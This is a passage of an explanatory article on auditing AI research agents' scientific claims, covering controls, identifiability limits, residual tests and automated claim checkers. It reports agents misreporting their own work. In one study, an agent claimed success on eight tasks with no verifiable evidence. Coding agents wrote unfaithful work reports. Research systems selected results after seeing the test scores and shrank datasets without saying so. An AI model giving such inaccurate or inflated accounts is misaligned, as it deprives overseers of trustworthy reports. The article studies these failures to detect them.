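| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 72.4% |

The first percentage in each row covers the whole mixture and the second covers only the new designs for myoglobin, so the trend in each matters more than the gap between the two. Judged by enrichment alone, the second round looked like clear progress because nearly twice as many strands were enriched. After the correction, however, the share of binders had fallen by almost two-thirds. In the comparison used for the specificity figure, designs meant for other proteins stuck to myoglobin more often (72 of 517) than designs meant for myoglobin (17 of 183).

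An agent worked out the reason from the raw counts without human help. Of the strands that bound indiscriminately, 97% were G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds that stick to many surfaces. The agents had used this shape for about 60% of their myoglobin designs. In the third round, they used other shapes for 72% of the designs, and those designs produced 180 of the 184 binders.

Replicates would not have exposed the problem, because a strand that sticks to beads tends to do so every time. When two operators separately tested the third set of strands, their enrichment scores had a correlation of 0.84 for myoglobin and about 0.75 for bare beads.

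Uncorrected data can also mislead later work. A classifier trained on the early rounds without the bare-bead correction learned to favour G-quadruplexes, and its predictions for later strands were in the wrong direction. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, had the same preference. It gave high scores to 25 designs in the third round, and none of them bound. Its agreement with the enrichment data would not have confirmed anything, because both favoured the same sticky shape.

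The agents made the diagnosis, but they could do so only because people had included the bare beads and the other proteins. Cutts and colleagues also had no comparison group without feedback and none without a reasoning agent, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the agents' reasoning.

Some doubt remains about the final myoglobin binders. None of the four published myoglobin aptamers that the team tested as positive controls bound in this set-up, whereas all four published thrombin aptamers did. The team also tested eight thrombin designs individually, with a different readout, and six bound more strongly as the concentration rose. They did no such test for myoglobin, and they did not test close relatives of it, such as haemoglobin. The data support "these strands stick to myoglobin beads more than to bare beads" better than "these strands recognise only myoglobin".

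### What identifies a signal

In the two-sensor example, an experimenter could use each of the usual methods as follows:

| Method | What to do | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Read both sensors with neither substance present | The apparatus produces part of the reading by itself |
| Control | Add B while holding A fixed | Only A affects sensor 1 |
| Second sensor | Solve the two equations together | Mixtures of A and B that fit only one sensor |
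| Known standard | Read both sensors with a known amount of pure A, then of pure B | The values 0.6 and 0.2 are wrong |

Cheng and colleagues imaged a crystal whose atomic spacing is known, so they could check the agent's reports by looking for a repeating pattern at that spacing. They scored how far the pattern stood out from the background. Tips that the agents had successfully prepared scored between 79.5 and 295.4, while the operator's best score with the bent tip was 46.

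Agents can use controls to reject a favourable result. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that proposed a law for predicting how a large group of nitrogen-vacancy centres responds to microwave pulses. The lead agent, called the principal investigator, rejected the first experimental design because simple interpolation would have predicted the same results as the law. For the next design, it fixed ten accuracy criteria and a set of controls before data collection began.

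The first full run met all ten criteria. But in one control, the signal changed when the phase of every pulse was shifted by the same amount, which should have had no effect. Another agent found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The principal investigator declared the run inconclusive. The agents revised the procedure, randomised the order of the measurements and ran it again for six hours without relaxing the criteria. This time every control passed. The main measured difference was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot. The law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation predicted zero.

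In this study, agents did not accept a result that agreed with their own theory. But this is only one study, and the laboratory's human designers had built it around agents criticising one another. The agents had also agreed in advance that a failed control would make a run inconclusive, so they could not easily explain the failure away.

### Different laws that fit the same recordings

Under the law in that study, an experimenter also needs L² + 1 different calibration settings for sequences of up to L pulses, or 10 for three pulses. With fewer, two different groups of spins can give identical calibration readings but respond differently to an unmeasured sequence.

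Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, prove a general version of this limit. Their main example is an object circling a fixed centre. In suitable units, the inward acceleration at distance r is 1/r² under one law, as in gravity, and r under another, as with an ideal spring. Both laws give an acceleration of 1 at r = 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle, with the same timing, under either law. Nobody could tell which law is correct from a recording of this motion, even a perfect one that lasted forever.

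A different starting point can. At r = 2, the acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. If the experimenter releases the object there from rest, its distance from the centre after 0.4 units of time differs by d = 0.138 between the two laws. Suppose each reading has noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1, and an agent averages n releases and picks the law with the closer prediction. It picks the wrong law with probability

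Φ(−√n · d / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the circular orbit, d is zero and the probability stays at one half.

| Repeats | Wrong choice from the circular orbit | Wrong choice from the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.3% |

Two laws may predict the same average readings in every experiment the apparatus allows. If κ is the largest difference between any two such laws, the worst-case mean squared error of any method is at least κ²/4. The data are the same under the two laws that differ by κ, so the method must give the same answer for both, and the best single answer lies halfway between them, at a distance of κ/2 from each. A stronger model or a longer analysis doesn't lower this limit. If κ is zero, enough well-chosen runs can make the error as small as desired, provided that the set of candidate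 laws meets some technical conditions.

The sensor can contribute to the ambiguity, because the readings could be identical if every length in an experiment were twice as large and the sensor half as sensitive. Yuan and Liu note that an experimenter may then need a known physical reference to determine the scale, much as the agents in the simulated reactor needed to know the weight of a layer.

An agent could confidently reject the spring law and still have little basis for reporting that the force falls with the square of the distance. An acceleration of 1/r also produces the same circular orbit, and after the release its prediction differs from that of the inverse-square law by only 0.02. With the same noise, an agent choosing between these two laws after 16 releases would be wrong about a third of the time.

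## Checking a stated law against the recorded runs

An agent's recorded runs often show that its stated law is too broad, though they may not show which law is correct. In Eulig's detector study, the agents' own tables contained the numbers that contradicted their general rules. A reader with the raw data can look for such contradictions without using the apparatus.

### One claim at a time

The audit has five steps:

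1. Split the summary into single claims. "Heating raises the output by 1.45 units per 10 °C" contains three: the reading goes up with temperature, it goes up by this amount, and heating is the cause. Each needs different evidence.
2. For each claim, write down the quantity, the size of the effect, the scope, the supporting runs, the number of replicates and the sensor. Blanks in this list often show where the overclaim is.
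3. Recompute the number from the raw data.
4. Look for runs that contradict the claim, including runs the agent didn't cite.
5. Rewrite the claim so that it fits what the runs support.

In the second step, the agent's own write-up doesn't count as a supporting run. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit of four research agents in which a language model linked each claim to evidence. A separate program then confirmed that the quoted evidence existed and wasn't just the same claim restated in the report.

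The third step is easy to do badly. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) automates part of it with a program that searches an agent's logs for every decimal number in its report. If the report names a log file, the number has to appear in that file with the right sign. This catches copying errors. But in one test case, a script had divided the errors for one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. Every error figure in the report was wrong, and the search missed this because the script had written the same wrong figures to the log. The reader therefore has to start from the raw readings, not from values the agent has already processed. The search also missed a conclusion that was too strong for the correctly copied numbers it was based on.

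The rewritten claim in step five describes the runs that led to it, but those runs don't test it. To handle this, VeriLoop keeps a ledger of claims and doesn't mark one as supported if its wording changed after the latest evidence came in.

An agent can also narrow a claim so far that it says little of interest. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) scored agents' claims separately for how well the analysis supported them and for how much they added to a simple first look at the data. In one comparison, another language model gave a plain agent running on Qwen3.5-plus an average of 4.27 out of 5 for support but only 2.51 for added value. An auditor who rewards only support will therefore favour agents that just restate their tables.

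### Three readings and a straight line

Suppose an agent makes single runs at 20, 30 and 40 °C, which read 10.2, 11.9 and 13.1. It reports that the output rises by "1.45 units per 10 °C". The list from step two looks like this:

| Item | In the agent's summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Output" | The reading of one sensor |
| Size | 1.45 units per 10 °C | Three readings, no interval |
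| Scope | Not stated | 20 to 40 °C |
| Supporting runs | Not cited | One each at 20, 30 and 40 °C |
| Replicates | Not stated | None |
| Sensor | Not described | No blank, control or second sensor |

Next comes the number. The mean temperature is 30 °C and the mean reading is 11.73. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 29 / 200 = 0.145 units per degree,

or 1.45 per 10 °C, so the agent's arithmetic is right. The line fits closely:

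| Temperature | Reading | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 10.2 | 10.28 | −0.08 |
| 30 °C | 11.9 | 11.73 | +0.17 |
| 40 °C | 13.1 | 13.18 | −0.08 |

The squared differences add up to 0.0417, and the squared distances of the readings from their mean add up to 4.247. This gives R² = 1 − 0.0417/4.247 = 0.99, which looks like strong evidence.

The uncertainty of the slope tells a different story. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, so three readings leave only 3 − 2 = 1 degree of freedom for estimating the noise:

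s = √(0.0417 / 1) = 0.204

standard error of the slope = s / √200 = 0.0144 per degree, or 0.144 per 10 °C

With one degree of freedom, the multiplier t is 12.71, as it was for a mean of two readings. The 95% interval is 1.45 ± 12.71 × 0.144, or 1.45 ± 1.83, which is about −0.4 to 3.3. This interval includes zero, so the runs don't establish that temperature has any effect.

R² is so high because a line can easily fit three points closely. Pure noise would fit a rising or falling line at least this well about one time in 16. In fact, these are the same three numbers used earlier as replicates of the powder experiment at 60 °C, where they differed only because of noise.

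An independent estimate of the noise could support or undermine the agent's claim, even with the same three new readings. If the noise estimated from 31 earlier runs at one setting had been 0.2, the interval for the slope would be about 1.2 to 1.7, and the reported figure would be quite good. If the estimate had been 1.5, the interval would be −0.7 to 3.6.

The logs may also contain the times of the runs. If the agent worked upwards from 20 to 40 °C, steady sensor drift could have produced the same three readings even if temperature had no effect, and the interval does not account for this drift.

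A claim that fits these data would be:

In single runs at 20, 30 and 40 °C, the sensor read 10.2, 11.9 and 13.1. A straight line fitted to these readings has a slope of 1.45 units per 10 °C, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.3. Because the interval includes zero, the readings do not establish an effect of temperature. No run repeated a setting or tested other temperatures, and no test identified what the sensor responds to.

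This is longer and less exciting than the original, but another agent could plan its next experiment from it.

### How far a law misses its own data

With more readings, the reader can test whether a law explains the data it came from. The residual test measures each miss in units of noise. For n readings yᵢ with noise σ, and a law that predicts f(xᵢ), a common version is

misfit = √[ (1/n) Σ ((yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / σ)² ].

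A correct law gives a misfit of about 1, because noise alone makes the measurements differ from its predictions by about σ. A misfit of 4 means that noise alone doesn't explain the difference between the law and the data.

The noise level σ has to come from replicates or from a known property of the instrument. If the reader estimates it from the law's own misses, the misfit comes out near 1 for any law, right or wrong. The value of σ matters a lot for the three-temperature line, whose largest miss is only about a tenth of the noise if σ is 1.5. If σ is 0.02, the same miss is eight times the noise, and the relationship can't be a straight line.

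*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 31 archived runs on DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with hidden force laws. The agents were built on three frontier models. One agent had submitted a law that missed its own observations by 3.7σ. Noise alone would make a single reading miss by that much about once in 4,600 readings. The agent could have calculated the misfit before submitting, using only data it already had.

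The replay also turned up a failure that the residual test can't catch. Another agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong force law predicts nearly the same motion as the right one. The agent's law fit all its data and matched the benchmark's held-out paths to within the noise, but the force in it was wrong. He and colleagues therefore recommend also recording the "envelope", the range the agent has explored on each experimental setting. They describe one run with each failure but don't say how many of the 31 runs failed in either way, so we can't tell how common the failures are.

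They then showed both readings to an agent after every experiment and required it to acknowledge them in a sentence before acting. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent tried twelve laws with the panel and twelve without it:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the agent's own data | More than 20 times the noise level | About twice the noise level |
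| Score for the explanation (pass mark 0.75) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Error on new paths | Low enough to pass | About 90 times smaller |

In the fourth round with the panel, the agent wrote that its fit was "far above the noise scale" and decided to test whether the particles differed from one another. Until then it had been stuck at the same level as the agent without the panel. This plausibly explains how the reading helped, but the evidence is one run with the panel and one without, and He and colleagues present it only as a worked example. They also mention that when they put the same readings at the top of the prompt, the agent never referred to them during an entire run.

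An agent can accept a poor fit even when it is shown the misfit. In the heated-plate test of Weston and colleagues, the fitting tool reports the misfit at every thermometer. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting still took its final answers from fits with a median misfit of 21 times the noise. The median was 1.4 times the noise for GPT-6 Astra and 1.5 times for Claude Fable 5.2, and both models gave far more reliable ranges than Opus did.

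An answer can still be right when the misfit is large. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus used fits with a median misfit of 5.1, yet 99% of the ranges it submitted contained the true value (93% if runs that ended without an answer count as misses), because it was more selective about the data it trusted and gave ranges that reflected its uncertainty. The other models happened to use well-fitted data in 19 cases, and even then their ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 41% in the remaining cases. This is a small sample, but it is consistent with the second failure in the replay.

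Identifying the missing physics didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Opus identified it in 35% of these cases at its default setting, but 23% of its ranges in those cases still missed the true value. When Astra had not identified the missing physics, its ranges contained the true value 82% of the time. An auditor who reads only the explanation could therefore accept a wrong range or reject a correct one.

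### Two checks on an explanation

The residual test concerns the numbers a law predicts. Eulig proposes two checks on the explanation an agent gives for them. The first tests the direction of an effect at a setting that the agent did not use to justify its claim. The rule that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated with prompt B, that electrons always have the wider spread of arrival times, is a good case to follow through:

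1. Write down the explanation. The agent argued that an electron's shower spreads its light over a longer time than a muon's track does.
2. Turn it into a prediction about direction at a neighbouring setting. If the explanation holds beyond 10 metres, electrons should also have the wider spread at 20 metres.
3. Find the data for that setting, or make one more run if there are none. The agent already had data at 20 metres.
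4. Compare. The spread was 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the prediction fails and a person should review the claim.

A reader can make this check with only the agent's claim and trustworthy data, without knowing the right answer. It applies to any explanation that implies which way a result should change. In one episode outside the seven that Eulig counts as right results with wrong explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that its measure separated muons from electrons almost completely at 10 metres, and worked best at short distances. Eulig recomputed the separation as the chance that the measure puts a random muon event and a random electron event in the right order. That chance was 56% at 10 metres and 68% at 15 metres, compared with 50% for guessing.

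The second check is for agents that built their explanation on a faulty observable. Using the same recorded events, the reader computes an observable that experts already know to be sound and checks whether the agent's explanation still holds. This exposes the error of the three Claude agents that measured early light in a window whose length varied from event to event. With a fixed window, muons had the higher early fraction in the same data at both 10 and 17 metres (0.28 versus 0.14 at 17 metres).

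This check is quick, but someone must already know a good observable. It suits replications and well-understood apparatus. In a new field, probably only the first check is available.

Together, the checks catch all seven cases, four by direction and three by recomputation. Eulig points out that this isn't a detection rate, because the checks came after the cases. A test designed around seven known failures is almost certain to catch them, especially when a contradiction in the agent's own data was already a criterion for counting a failure. Even if Eulig had fixed the checks beforehand, seven out of seven would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%. A usable rate would also need a count of false alarms, and Eulig doesn't report how many of the other 21 episodes the checks would flag.

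The first check can raise false alarms because it can depend on the direction of an effect in one noisy run. At 25 metres, the spread pointed the wrong way in 5 of 26 single runs. One of the four cases caught by direction, Flash with prompt D, depends on such a chance reversal. The flag was still useful because the agent had explained the reversal away without testing it, but it doesn't prove that the rule fails at 25 metres. Comparing the difference with its standard error, or repeating the run, would make false alarms less likely.

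Both checks can only reject an explanation. A wrong one that happens to predict the right direction at the chosen setting will pass.

### Reports that cite their runs

A stated law is much easier to check if the agent's report shows which runs each conclusion comes from. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a test called LongChang. An agent explores a simulated room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns. It can push, throw and hold the objects, and build instruments such as a pendulum. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law differs from ordinary physics. In one room, heavier objects fall more slowly. The prompt tells the agent only to explore freely and report what it learns.

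The final report has two parts. The first lists experiments by turn number, with the action, the conditions and the observed result. The second lists conclusions, each with four entries:

- the claim, including its objects, scope and conditions
- the assumptions behind it, both checked and unchecked
- the turns that supply the evidence
- the reasoning from those results to the claim

The agent must leave out any conclusion that no turn supports and any explanation that it didn't write in its notes during the exploration. The second rule makes it harder to invent a neat explanation afterwards.

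Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compares the report with the full record, including turns the report doesn't mention, and gives it two separate grades. A report is "correct" if it identifies the altered law with its objects, conditions and triggers, and "supported" if the recorded experiments justify every claim at the certainty the agent gave it. A lucky guess can be correct without being supported, and the reverse can happen when a report makes a modest claim that covers only part of the law.

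The table shows eight of the twelve models. The other four scored below 5% on both grades. The percentages are based on 42 reports per model on altered rooms, and the last column covers three reports on the ordinary room.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Both | Reports rejected in the ordinary room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
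| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 0 of 3 |

Astra and Opus 5 found the right law about equally often, so a test that graded only the answer would barely separate them. But all except one of Astra's reports stayed within its evidence, and none of Opus's did. Of Astra's 42 reports, 34 fell short of the full law but did not overgeneralise, because the evidence supported their claims. In one room, for example, Astra established that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it acts on other red balls. When the researchers gave Astra an explicit task and a clue about the law, the share of correct reports rose to 31.0% and the share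 of supported ones stayed at 97.6%.

The ordinary room gives more direct evidence of overclaiming, because there was no unusual law to find. Across all twelve models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without support. A DeepSeek model pushed a ball equally hard on a grey tile and elsewhere, saw it travel farther on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. An auditor who checked the cited turns in the record would see that motion and know that a fair comparison requires the ball to start from rest.

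I would treat the zeros with some care.

The judge comes from the same company as the two models whose reports it most often found supported, and no person checked its verdicts. A single unsupported statement fails a whole report. Because every model used the same format, the results don't show whether having to cite runs made any of them more careful. The format does let a reader find the relevant run quickly.

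### When only a new run can decide

Sometimes two explanations fit all the recorded runs, so analysing those runs can't show which is right. In another LongChang room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each collision was flipping both balls to the other colour. Astra tested this by making two red balls collide, which should leave both red if they swap and turn both blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which fits swapping but not flipping.

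A new run is also needed when nobody has estimated the noise, when the claim covers conditions that no run tested, or when nobody has identified the source of a signal. The three-temperature claim has all of these problems.

The best place for the new run depends on how the claim might be wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) explains why, following earlier work by the psychologists Klayman and Ha. If a rule is too narrow, it will pass every test inside its scope, and only a test outside can expose the error. Tests outside the scope can't refute a rule that is too broad, so the tester has to look inside for a case where it fails.

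In FALSIFYBENCH's guessing games, a model has to work out a hidden rule, and models that tested outside their current rule won more often. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 75% of games. But the games start from examples that suggest too narrow a rule, such as three vertebrates when the answer is "animals", whereas an agent that overgeneralises has too broad a rule. To try to refute "the reading rises with temperature", an agent should measure at untested temperatures where the rule predicts a rise, such as 60 or 90 °C.

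*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) selects experiments where the candidate explanations disagree most. A curve that flattens out can pass exactly through the three temperature readings. At 25 °C, it differs from the straight line by only 0.1 units, so another run there would barely help to choose between them. At 60 °C, the line predicts 16.1 and the curve 14.0. If the noise is 1.5, one run at 60 °C would still be closer to the wrong prediction about a quarter of the time, and the average of four runs about 8% of the time.

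The agent should write down its prediction before the run. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) enforces this in a system that stores each rule with its scope and evidence. The system fixes the criteria for success and failure before an experiment starts, and the result can also be inconclusive. The event that suggested a rule can never validate it by itself. If the agent infers from one batch that a compound decomposes at 90 °C, the rule has to hold again in a later episode with a different batch before the agent may rely on it. A counterexample narrows the rule to the scope that the remaining evidence supports, and if too little evidence remains, the agent may no longer rely on the rule.

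In a simulated reactor laboratory, agents with this system completed 83.3% of the standard tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the comparison systems completed none. The experiment tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rules about independent evidence. The models used, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, are well behind the strongest current ones.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) makes the general argument for runs designed to refute a claim. An agent writing software can run the program, and each failed test rules something out. But an agent reanalysing a fixed dataset can keep changing the method until a pattern appears, and each change may add another plausible explanation. Only new measurements that could have come out differently reduce the number of explanations. Until someone takes such measurements,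 Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's empirical findings as hypotheses.

In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was asked to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent estimated that depression questionnaire scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 lower). Converted to the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher (interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

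These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest, because the second interval contains the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found, so reading it as "no link" would itself be an overgeneralisation. The agents were also following instructions, so the example shows how much freedom the data leave an analyst, not what an agent would do unprompted. Fa and Culjak's main point still holds. A trial that assigns people to take vitamin D or a placebo could show whether vitamin D affects mood, but a survey can't, because people who spend more time outdoors, for example, may have both more vitamin D and better moods.

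Fa and Culjak want every claim that an agent helps to produce to come with a serious attempt to refute it. People used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can try to refute it just as quickly. This holds for checks that use existing data, such as recomputing a slope or testing a direction at another setting, but less so for the experiments mentioned in their title, since an agent doesn't make a furnace heat faster or a clinical trial cheaper. For the three-temperature claim, the recalculation takes seconds, while repeating each setting and adding 60 °C would take several more runs.

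## How well automated checks find unsupported claims

A person can check three temperature readings in a few minutes, but a research agent may produce thousands of lines of code and logs for a single report. Several groups have therefore used another language model or an ordinary program to do the checking. Whether this helps depends on how many unsupported claims the checker finds and how many sound claims it rejects.

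### Misses and false alarms

For a checker that flags unsupported claims, a false negative is an unsupported claim that it passes, and a false positive is a sound claim that it flags. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Many studies combine the two in one score:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsupported claims it flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A perfect checker scores 1.

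*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tested a detector on coding agents' reports of their finished work, which contained errors the agents had made on their own. One agent, for example, claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code used a "Load more" button. The detector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. A baseline method flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct.

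These scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful and that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Out of 100 such claims, it would catch about 17 of the 20 unfaithful ones and raise about 2 false alarms. If only 2 claims in 100 were unfaithful, it would still raise about 2 false alarms, and more than half of its flags would be wrong.

That is a good result, but the task is easier than judging a general claim. A checker can look in the saved code to see whether a page has a button, but it needs more judgement to decide whether three runs support a rule.

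### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much the records help. They studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to work on an invented puzzle, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers tested for four failures:

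- choosing easy or unsuitable benchmarks
- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training
- reporting only the more flattering of two equally valid measures
- post hoc selection, where the system looks at the test results before it decides which experiment to report

Neither system showed clear evidence of data leakage or of deliberate cheating with the metrics. Both did sometimes shrink the dataset or invent a new one without disclosing it in the papers they wrote. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four benchmarks in the list.

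Post hoc selection was strong in both systems. The researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. The earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), reports that The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Of the four failures, this one is closest to overgeneralising from noise, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck and so overstates how well the method will do on new data.

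The researchers then asked a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the failures. The 2025 version used 200 projects for each failure, half of them faulty:

| Failure | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | With logs and code: faulty projects flagged | With logs and code: sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
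| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the classifier flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless. It became useful when it also had the logs and code. In the 2026 version, which adds undisclosed changes to the dataset as a fifth failure, the logs and code raised accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%.

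Human-written papers are also hard to check from their text. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, models searched 83 published papers for 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found only about a fifth of them.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. When half the projects are faulty, as in this test, about 72% of the flags are correct. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% would be correct.

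The test may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers planted two of the four failures, leakage and misused measures, by editing the code and logs of existing projects. The other two arose naturally. Logs and code raised accuracy by 35 and 25 percentage points on the planted failures, but only by 15 and 17 on the natural ones. A deliberate edit to the code may be easier to spot than a poor choice the system made itself, but two failures of each kind are too few to show that planting made the difference. The classifier also received detection rules written for each failure, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating it as a general auditor.

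### Planted errors in DiscoveryAgent's reports

In a newer experiment, auditors had much better records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps every version of its code and saves its full state after every query, including the agents' conversations, the results so far and the current report. The researchers wanted to know whether this makes the system's claims easier to audit than those of an AI scientist called Kosmos and a general coding agent that worked in a loop.

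All three systems had built a classifier for variable stars. The researchers took 50 claims from each final report and used Claude models to corrupt 25 of them, then repeated this with four other random selections. The corruptions were of eight types:

- a changed number
- a changed sample size
- an inflated effect
- a stronger interpretation of a result
- a deleted caveat
- a false statement about the method
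- a false statement about statistical significance
- a false statement about validation

The auditor, whose strongest version was GPT-5.6 Sol, could read and search the system's files but couldn't change them, rerun the research or use the internet. It labelled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor's F1 was 0.965, about what it would score by finding 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raising one false alarm. It scored lower with the other two systems' records, and its lead over weaker auditors was larger there.

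When the auditor had only the reports, its F1 dropped to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have passed most of the corrupted claims or called them uncertain, which is understandable when it had nothing to compare them with.

Auditors sometimes missed corrupted claims even when they had the records. One corruption of a Kosmos claim raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors detected it. The summary they needed only pointed to another file that contained the true value. In the coding agent's report, the corruption removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. This example is the closest to overgeneralisation,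 since deleting a caveat makes a claim broader without changing any number.

Queen and colleagues built the system that did best, so they checked whether its corrupted claims were easier to spot. It kept its lead after they adjusted for difficulty. A more serious limit is that the test counts every claim the researchers didn't corrupt as sound. If DiscoveryAgent had overgeneralised on its own, flagging the error would have counted as a false alarm. And if the agent had written the same overbroad rule in its notes and its report, an auditor that compared the two would have found no mismatch. Queen and colleagues accept that the scores measure how well auditors find errors in the records, not whether the science is correct.

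They also tested whether the auditor could help people find errors. The team inserted 36 errors into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, and eight machine-learning researchers each spent up to an hour looking for errors in it. Four had the paper and the code and could not use AI. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent they could question.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
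|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The second group found 14 times as many inserted errors as the first, but still only about 10% of them (3.5 out of 36). The figure is low partly because the team had removed the easiest errors beforehand. The other problems that people reported may have been real faults in the paper rather than false alarms. The study had only four people in each group and no group that used an ordinary AI assistant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from DiscoveryAgent's record-keeping.

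Limited time matters more as reports get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies auditors who can check only a fixed number of claims. Suppose a report contains one false claim, and an auditor checks five random claims and judges each correctly. The auditor misses the false claim 50% of the time if the report makes 10 claims and 94% of the time if it makes 80. An agent that adds dozens of true but trivial statements therefore makes its report harder to check, even if it doesn't intend to.

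### Refusing claims that lack evidence

Software can reject any claim submitted without evidence, rather than search for bad claims afterwards. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model. When prompts only told the agent to reflect on and criticise its own work, it claimed success on all eight, but Chen found no verifiable evidence for any of these claims.

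EviBound adds two gates. Before a task runs, the first checks that the agent has named the files and measurements that would prove success, and rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second queries a database of logged runs to confirm that the run exists, that it finished, and that the files are there. If the task specifies measurements, the second gate also checks that they fall within an agreed range.

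| Set-up | Verified tasks | The other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success without evidence |
| Second gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper gives both) | The gate rejected two |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The first gate blocked one |

The improvement is large, but the starting point was zero partly because logging was optional in the prompts-only set-up. An agent could have done some of the work without recording it where the checker looked. Chen also reports a 25% hallucination rate for the second gate alone, but that gate rejected both of the claims behind this figure, so neither would have reached a report. The first gate was useful because it fixed badly specified tasks before the agent wasted time on them. It may also have raised a false alarm, because the agent completed the blocked task, with evidence, when that gate was absent.

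Chen ran each task only once per set-up, although the agent may behave differently when a task is repeated. Chen argues that one run is enough because a logged run either exists or doesn't, but that only shows that the database check is repeatable. Even if we count the eight tasks as independent trials, finding no false claims is compatible with a true rate as high as 37%.

EviBound would not prevent overgeneralisation. An agent that logged three heating runs and a slope of 1.45 would have all the files it needed to pass, but could still write that the reading rises with temperature everywhere.

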